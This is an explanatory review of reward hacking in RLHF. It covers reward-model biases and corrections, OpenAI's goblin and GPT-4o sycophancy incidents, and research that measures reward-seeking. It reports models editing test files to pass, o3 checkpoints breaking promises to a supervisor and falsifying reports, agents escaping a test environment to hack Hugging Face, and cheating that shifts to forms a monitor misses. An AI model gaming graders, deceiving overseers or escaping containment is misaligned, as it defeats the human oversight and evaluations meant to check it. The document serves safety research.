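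The distance still matters a lot, because errors in the score have an exponential effect. Suppose the proxy overrates an answer by half a point. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, this multiplies the answer's odds relative to a correctly scored one by $e^{0.5/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The factor is 1.6 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 148 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same exponential term to explain why a weak penalty leads to reward hacking.

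Early stopping, with or without a penalty, and tuning N both require gold scores to locate the peak. A few early measurements may be enough to fit the curve and predict the rest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure for best-of-N that looks for the amount of selection that gives the highest true reward. DeepSeek used a simpler version of the same remedy when it limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training.

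Developers can also go further by retraining the proxy on fresh labels along the way. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and the coefficients stay the same, Gao and colleagues calculate a total gain of

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

Four rounds would more than double the gain at the distance where a single round would peak. This estimate is optimistic because the formula fails for very short rounds and nobody has shown that the coefficients stay constant.

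Many developers now train without a KL penalty, at least when a fixed rule supplies the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites several large runs that succeeded without one, and describes the penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix the proxy. Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a judge.

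Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising the size of the gradient instead. They argue that exploits are often narrow peaks, where one odd format gets a high score and very similar answers don't. The penalty steers training towards policies whose scores change little when their parameters change. In one experiment, they trained a small model on GSM8K with a language-model judge that was given the correct answers. True accuracy kept improving with the penalty, but without it the gradient grew suddenly and accuracy collapsed. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and the method offers no protection against broad errors, such as a reward model giving high scores to all long answers.

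*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers in best-of-N sampling. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and deducts points where the prediction is poor. On GSM8K, accuracy under ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, but with the deduction it kept rising. The method can also penalize very good answers because they are unusual.

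### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it is harder to train a policy that gets undeservedly high scores from all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining five reward models' scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

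Suppose five reward models score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all score another answer 1.2. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.4, only because of the 3.0. Its lowest score is 0.9, and its mean minus half the variance is about 1.1, so both cautious rules choose the second answer.

Coste and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with open models and made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. The five proxies were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 75% with the noisy labels and 30% with correct ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the proxies' scores did when the labels were noisy.

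Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a weak KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss in final score. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Ensembles did less well with real human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 samples, their top choices differed more than half the time.

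That diversity improved best-of-N selection on Reddit summaries. When a single reward model was used to select the summary, a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining. The ensembles with varied pretraining also led to the least over-optimisation under reinforcement learning, but they didn't always prevent it.

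The ensembles failed where all their members shared a mistake. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in the preference data. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. In each case the members agreed, so checking for disagreement could not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

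The difference from the synthetic results makes sense, because randomly flipped labels don't teach a consistent preference, whereas labellers' slight preference for copied text affects every model trained on their choices. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that if the errors of $n$ reward models average out to zero, training on their mean score approaches the ideal result, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also proved that if the models share a bias, training approaches the ideal result for the biased score, and adding more models doesn't help.

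Ensembles also take more compute, because several models must score every answer and the most useful kind of ensemble requires several pretraining runs. The models' scores also need a common zero, because each model can add its own constant to its scores for each prompt. Without a common zero, the lowest of five scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by training each model so that its scores for the two answers in a pair sum to a value close to zero.

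An information-theoretic approach tries to remove exploitable features from a single reward model. *InfoRM* (2024) passes each answer through an information bottleneck, a compressed representation that carries as little information as possible while still predicting which answer people preferred. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) writes the training objective as the usual preference term minus a penalty on how far the representation departs from a fixed distribution. Features that don't help predict the labels should drop out. But if labellers like flattery or copied sentences, those features do help predict the labels, so the bottleneck keeps them and the policy can still exploit them. *InfoRM* also uses the compressed representation to detect over-optimisation during training.

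## ChatGPT's goblins and GPT-4o's flattery

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI published accounts of two unwanted habits that its models had learned from their reward signals. ChatGPT began to flatter users, and later to mention goblins. The synthetic experiments with a gold reward model had shown that such failures were possible, but these two reached the public.

### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise didn't look alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one a few months later.

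ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called Nerdy, which was instructed to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI audited the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were or how many answers were affected.

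Comparing answers to the same task was sensible, since scores for different prompts aren't comparable. But answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. Rescoring the same answers with a plainer word in place of "goblin" would show whether the word itself made a difference. The cause matters little for training, because the policy learns whatever tends to appear in high-scoring answers.

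OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also appeared in answers written without them. The company tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The same network writes both kinds of answer, so an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others. The KL penalty on such a habit is tiny. Raising the share of answers that mention a goblin from one in 1,000 to one in 100, with nothing else changed, produces a KL divergence of only 0.014 nats.

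Supervised fine-tuning then reinforced the habit. The reward favoured a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and goblins became more common in the model's output. OpenAI reused some of that output as fine-tuning examples, which trained the model to imitate it. This training doesn't use the reward, so a tic can persist after the reward that caused it is removed. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't give results from retraining without these examples, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from reusing the model's output and how much from direct transfer between prompts.

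OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

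### The flattery

The GPT-4o episode, a year earlier, was more serious. On 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

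By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed GPT-4o's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday.

OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

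Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can combine to reward flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.18. The frank answer still scores 0.12 higher after either change alone, but after both, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher and reinforcement learning begins to favour it.

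The update did well on the tests that OpenAI required before a launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to raise the same kind of signal. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. The only independent warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and decided to launch the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

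OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It planned an optional early testing phase and said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Another remedy was to let users choose among several default personalities, and training for a feature of this kind later produced the goblins.

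### A stray habit and a real preference

Nobody had asked for goblins, but the word happened to appear in answers that the Nerdy reward favoured. New human judgements of those answers might well have exposed the mismatch. Flattery is harder to catch because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than other answers, both in a study with hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations. The paper also finds that sycophancy can change people's perceptions and behaviour for the worse.

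A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reward flattery, and more ratings of the same kind would only reinforce this. To tell whether people's choices serve their interests, developers need evidence beyond those choices, such as how users fare later, or a written standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process did not test for it.

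### Biases in open reward models

OpenAI hasn't released the rewards behind either incident, so outsiders can't test them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests five open reward models for comparable biases. Four are recent, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth uses DeBERTa, an older language model, and does barely better than guessing on RewardBench 2.

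The table shows some of the results. The first two columns show how often each reward model scored a correct mathematics solution above a wrong one, before and after the correct one was padded. The third shows the average loss in accuracy when the correct answer expressed doubt, and the last shows how often the model preferred a user's wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Correct, usual length | Correct, padded | Loss from hedging | Agrees with wrong user |
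|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |

For the length test, Fein and colleagues took a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem, both usually under 200 words, and had a language model expand the right one to about 480. DeBERTa couldn't distinguish the right solution from the wrong one at their original length, but it strongly preferred the right one once it was expanded. The newer models more often preferred the short wrong solution. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can overcorrect. The overcorrection may apply mainly to padded mathematics, because on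 the varied answers in RewardBench 2 all five models' scores still tended to rise with length.

In the hedging test, the hedged version of each answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A hedge should lower the score only slightly when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Skywork's Llama model preferred the version without the hedge 99.7% of the time on questions it got right and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. A policy trained against it would learn to sound sure whether or not it was right. InstructGPT's reward model probably had the opposite bias, since its labellers had instructions to reward humility.

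The sycophancy test added a user's guess to the question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the guess, so agreeing with a wrong guess meant no longer ranking the correct answer first. The AllenAI model agreed with 99.6% of correct guesses and 58% of wrong ones. The most resistant model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen, still agreed with about a quarter of the wrong ones.

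Prompted judges can favour whichever of two answers comes first. These reward models score one answer at a time, but the order of the options in a question still affected them. On GSM8K questions that listed the options in a sentence, the accuracy of Skywork's Llama model differed by 24 points depending on whether the right option came first or last. On BigBench, a mixed collection of tasks, its accuracy was the same either way.

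The last test concerned the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten models, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, calculated how much more probable each answer was under that model than under the other nine, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations were weak, at around 0.1 on average, but the style of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, correlated positively with reward in all five reward models, at 0.18 to 0.37. They interpret this as a sign that reward models give higher scores to familiar phrasing. However, the test didn't hold quality constant, so part of the correlation could arise because answers in that style are better.

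### Removing a bias after training

A standard reward model's final layer, the reward head, computes the score as a weighted sum, $w \cdot h$, of the numbers $h$ that make up the model's internal state. Fein and colleagues propose removing the part of $h$ that carries a bias. For hedging, they collect the same answers with and without the hedge, average $h$ over each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $p$. They then replace $h$ with

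$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and a value of 1 removes the component completely. Suppose $h$ held just two numbers, one for correctness and one for hedging, with weights of 1 and −0.5. A correct but hedged answer at (1, 1) scores 0.5 and loses to a direct wrong answer at (0.6, 0), which scores 0.6. With the hedging component removed, the correct answer wins by 1 to 0.6.

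Fein and colleagues call this mechanistic reward shaping. It needs a few hundred examples and no retraining. It cut the average loss from hedging from 23 points to about zero. On MMLU, Skywork's Llama model then scored the direct version higher on 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong, so its scores now reflected some of its own uncertainty. However, the correction also made it score a needless hedge higher on about a third of the questions it got right.

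Results for the other biases were uneven. On padded solutions, the accuracy of AllenAI's model rose from 56% to 76%, while that of Skywork's Llama model rose only from 68% to 70%. Correcting for answer order helped DeBERTa a lot but barely helped some of the other models. The strength of the correction also needs tuning. One test put a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label after each answer. A full-strength correction raised the correlation between the label Skywork's larger Qwen model preferred and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered the correlation for Skywork's Llama model from 0.35 to 0.13.

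The method failed for sycophancy. On BigBench, the rate at which Skywork's larger Qwen model followed a wrong suggestion fell from 37% to 16%, but the rate at which a correct suggestion corrected the model's mistake also fell, from 57% to 17%. A user's belief is often useful evidence, and the method reduced its influence even when the belief was right.

Applying the length, order and hedging corrections together reduced general accuracy only slightly, with the average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count a drop of less than five points as acceptable, which is generous because only about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

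They also tried the length correction in best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, where average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa; accuracy with it rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. An earlier method that adjusts scores for length across all prompts did worse, at 61.2%. That method can remove the overall correlation between length and score but still leave a correlation among the answers to a single prompt, which are the only answers best-of-N compares.

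### Editing the reward head

The same correction can go into the weights. Since the score is a weighted sum,

$$w \cdot \big(h - \alpha(p \cdot h)p\big) = \big(w - \alpha(w \cdot p)p\big) \cdot h$$

so changing $w$ once gives exactly the same scores as changing $h$ for every answer. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the weights, and they find their directions from examples that have already fooled the reward model.

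Those examples come from RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair has a good answer and a "hacked" one with a deliberate or known flaw. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw, keeping the length and structure nearly the same, and law students reviewed the results. The flaws include invented court cases, a missing part of a legal test, reasoning that favours the outcome the user wants, and the removal of words such as "likely" where the law is uncertain. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark, and include fluent answers to the wrong question.

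Eight open reward models chose the good answer 68% to 84% of the time on average, but did far worse in some cases. When the cautious words were removed, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time, which fits the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues measured. Larger models were not always better, since a 20-billion-parameter model did worse overall than a Skywork model with 3 billion.

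For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four legal flaws that fool the model most often. It starts with about 20 training pairs per flaw and keeps only those where the model scored the hacked answer higher, sometimes as few as three. HARVE averages the difference in $h$ between the hacked and good answers to get one direction per flaw, then subtracts the part of $w$ that lies along these directions, multiplied by a chosen strength. Liu and colleagues chose strengths between 1.1 and 2.5. A strength above 1 reverses the preference, and at 2.5 the edited model penalises the feature 1.5 times as strongly as the original model rewarded it.

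Averaged over the eight models, the share of good answers chosen on the targeted flaws rose from 62% to 86%. Liu and colleagues state an average gain of 21 points, slightly less than the average of their individual results. Light fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with general preference data, reached only 70%. Performance on the other flaws stayed about the same, with five models improving and three getting worse by up to two points, although Liu and colleagues write that all eight improved.

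Scores rose by an average of about five points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. One model, RM-Mistral, gained 21 points, half of the total gain across models. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when choosing the strength of the edit, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent test.

HARVE improved results on the sycophantic flaws for all eight models, while Fein and colleagues found that linear corrections failed, but the two tests differed. In RewardHackBench, the answer that leans towards the user is always the worse one, so suppressing agreement does no harm. Fein and colleagues also included users who were right, and the corrections made results worse in those cases, which neither a developer nor a reward model can identify in advance.

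Liu and colleagues tested only how a reward model edited by HARVE chooses between fixed pairs, so nobody has yet shown that training with one produces a better policy. The method also needs access to the reward head, so it doesn't apply to generative judges.

### Retraining on failures the model finds itself

Both corrections need someone to suspect a bias and collect examples of it. OpenAI found the goblins partly because one researcher asked for the word to be put on a list. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to search for its own mistakes.

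REFORM starts with a policy trained to write the kind of answer that people preferred. At each step, it picks one of the policy's five most likely next tokens, choosing one that lowers the reward without making the text too unnatural. This should produce a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. It keeps an altered good answer if it scores below the original bad one, and an altered bad answer if it scores above the original good one. It then adds these answers to the training data with the presumed correct label.

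Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, where the reward model was most confident. They added up to one altered answer of each kind per pair, which enlarged the training set by about 10%. They then retrained a 7-billion-parameter reward model from scratch on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test had only 512 pairs, so both drops could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new examples took less compute but cut accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

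To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model pad the test answers, repeat or misspell harmful words, or put them in capitals. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones, though not with capital letters. The retrained models also lost less than models trained with RRM, a method that enlarges the training set eightfold. When Pathmanathan and Huang used the new reward model for best-of-16 selection, PPO and DPO, the answers were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful, according to a Gemini judge.

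REFORM's weak point is that it labels whatever the preference-trained policy writes as good, even after the search has distorted it. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the altered "good" answer is a rambling refusal full of misspellings. The original reward model gave it −3.6, and some of that low score was surely deserved. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could check such examples before training. But people's judgements and the policy can both be biased towards flattery, and REFORM would then treat a flattering answer's low score as a mistake to correct.

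## Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

A policy can exploit a reward model without representing it. For example, ChatGPT came to mention goblins more often because answers that mentioned them happened to score well. A more capable model may work out that its answers are being scored, infer which answers score well and answer accordingly. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed to measure it.

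### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

By Højmark and colleagues' definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes that grader rewards. A belief here means any information about the grader that the model acts on. The grader can be a reward model in training, a judge in testing or a monitor that watches the model in use. The definition covers a model that treats high scores as an end in themselves or pursues them for another reason, such as avoiding modification. A model may seek reward on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat.

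Reward hacking is unintended behaviour that scores highly, whatever produced it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, December 2026) gives examples of reward hacking without reward-seeking, and of the reverse. In a well-known early experiment, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly and crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race. That was reward hacking, but the agent had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't reward-seeking. Conversely, a model might notice that it could hard-code the results that a program's tests expect, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly. That would be reward-seeking without reward hacking. The developers would get the behaviour they wanted, but they might not if the model concluded that nobody was checking.

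### Why reading the reasoning isn't enough

Some models write out their thoughts about the grader. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

In many cases, though, models act on what they think the grader rewards without saying so in their written reasoning. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without reasoning about graders. Other evidence is mixed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The UK AI Security Institute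 (AISI) found that models often cheated on its tests without reasoning about it, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

Researchers could instead state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. But capable models often recognise this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried it, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

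### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to change its beliefs. They begin with a trivial choice, such as whether Python code builds a list with a one-line comprehension or a longer for-loop. They write a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader gives comprehensions higher scores. A language model extracts the facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos. They also produce a matching set in which another party, such as users of coding assistants, prefers for-loops.

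One copy of the model trains on both sets of documents. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader favours for-loops and users favour comprehensions. Both copies then attempt the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions. The documents describe each party's preferences but leave out how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

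The documents include a second party to rule out an innocent explanation. If they covered only the grader, a model might switch to comprehensions because it inferred that users wanted them too. This problem arose in early trials, when the team trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law and adopted comprehensions.

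The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls the resulting measure the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing party. The subscripts show whether each prefers $f$ or the alternative, $\neg f$. If the copy whose grader favours comprehensions uses them in 70% of its answers and the other copy uses them in 30%, the grader gap is 40 points. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that always followed the users would have a gap of −100. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, however often it used comprehensions.

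A feature that is already very common can't become much more common. The study therefore converts each rate $R$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, before averaging over several features. On this scale, the difference between 95% and 99% is about as large as the difference between 30% and 70% (1.65 and 1.69).

### Testing the method on known cases

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the copy trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to the copy rather than the measure, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this copy had learned its role least well.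 That is plausible, since the training did move the gaps towards users, but the result also shows that a small gap can be hard to interpret.

A more independent check used models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on coding tasks that rewarded passing unit tests, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over three opposing parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the hacking less strongly.

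The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only to tamper with tests would not make a model switch to comprehensions, so the training had probably made both models more responsive to whatever they thought the grader rewarded.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of the four parties and two directions of preference. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

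The average gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints, regardless of which party opposed the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on longer programming exercises.

Those comparisons between other parties help to show that the change was specific to the grader. But the grader gap would also grow while the other gaps stayed near zero if the model had always favoured the grader and later checkpoints simply recalled the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

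The most worrying result came from a test of honesty in which the model needed a particular tool to finish its task, but had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool in order to get the access it needed. New documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
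|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Training on documents that described a grader rewarding honesty had a larger effect. The model then nearly always kept its promise, even though OpenAI's leaders in those documents preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

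These percentages come from intermediate checkpoints of o3 without safety training, so they don't describe the model that customers used. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on millions of words of fiction may have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after. Random variation is a smaller worry, because the final rates stayed within four percentage points of one another when the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

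The method may also stop working, because it depends on the model accepting false beliefs that a more capable model might recognise as planted. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results. If they found no gap in a new model, they couldn't easily tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the procedure had failed.

### What this means for training, ranking and evaluation

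When a grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeking policy and one that shares its developers' aims give the same graded answers, so training favours neither. When the grader makes mistakes, training favours the reward-seeking policy. If developers notice misbehaviour and penalise it, the policy may learn only that this grader penalises that behaviour in this setting.

Selection among samples could also become less reliable. Cobbe and colleagues guard against wrong answers that score highly by taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions, which works because such answers are usually rare. If a policy tailors all its answers to what it expects the scorer to reward, most of them may share the same flaw, and the vote would then favor a flawed answer.

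The problem affects evaluation most directly. Grading with a scorer that wasn't used in training may not help, because a reward-seeking model can also adapt to an unfamiliar judge if it can guess the judge's standard. It may do well on alignment tests the same way it does well on coding tests, by working out what the grader rewards. A good result then doesn't show whether a model will behave well without supervision or is behaving well because it expects a grade.

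Anthropic says in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Reward-seeking is one possible reason that tests miss such problems, and another is that they don't cover the relevant situation.

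### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may behave worse elsewhere. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can lead to broader misalignment. An Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that had learned to cheat went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

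In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. One explanation is reward-seeking. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, and that the agents did it because they had learned to pursue high scores by whatever means a new situation offered. A habit carried over from training would be less likely to produce such unfamiliar behavior.

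A model can become more reward-seeking without developing other kinds of misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on varied coding environments that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. They also cheated in unfamiliar environments, though they sometimes missed obvious shortcuts. Both models sought reward more than they had before training, but the paper reports "basically no misalignment beyond reward hacking", both when the researchers questioned the models and when they tested them as agents.

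### Confining what a model learns from cheating

Developers often use a monitor, such as a prompted judge or a keyword search, to detect cheating during training and deduct reward for it. Suppose the monitor detects edits to test files but misses hard-coded answers. The penalty lowers the reward for editing test files but not for hard-coding, so training moves the policy towards hard-coding. By the end, the monitor may flag nothing even though the policy cheats as much as before.

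*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT, in which a monitor flags cheating but does not affect the reward. Flagged answers keep their high scores, so the policy has no incentive to hide its cheating from the monitor. The updates from these answers change only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developers remove after training.

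Removing the adapter can also prevent hacks that the monitor missed, probably because once the adapter makes the policy cheat, the rest of the network learns little from undetected cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that removing the adapter reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour while the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks.

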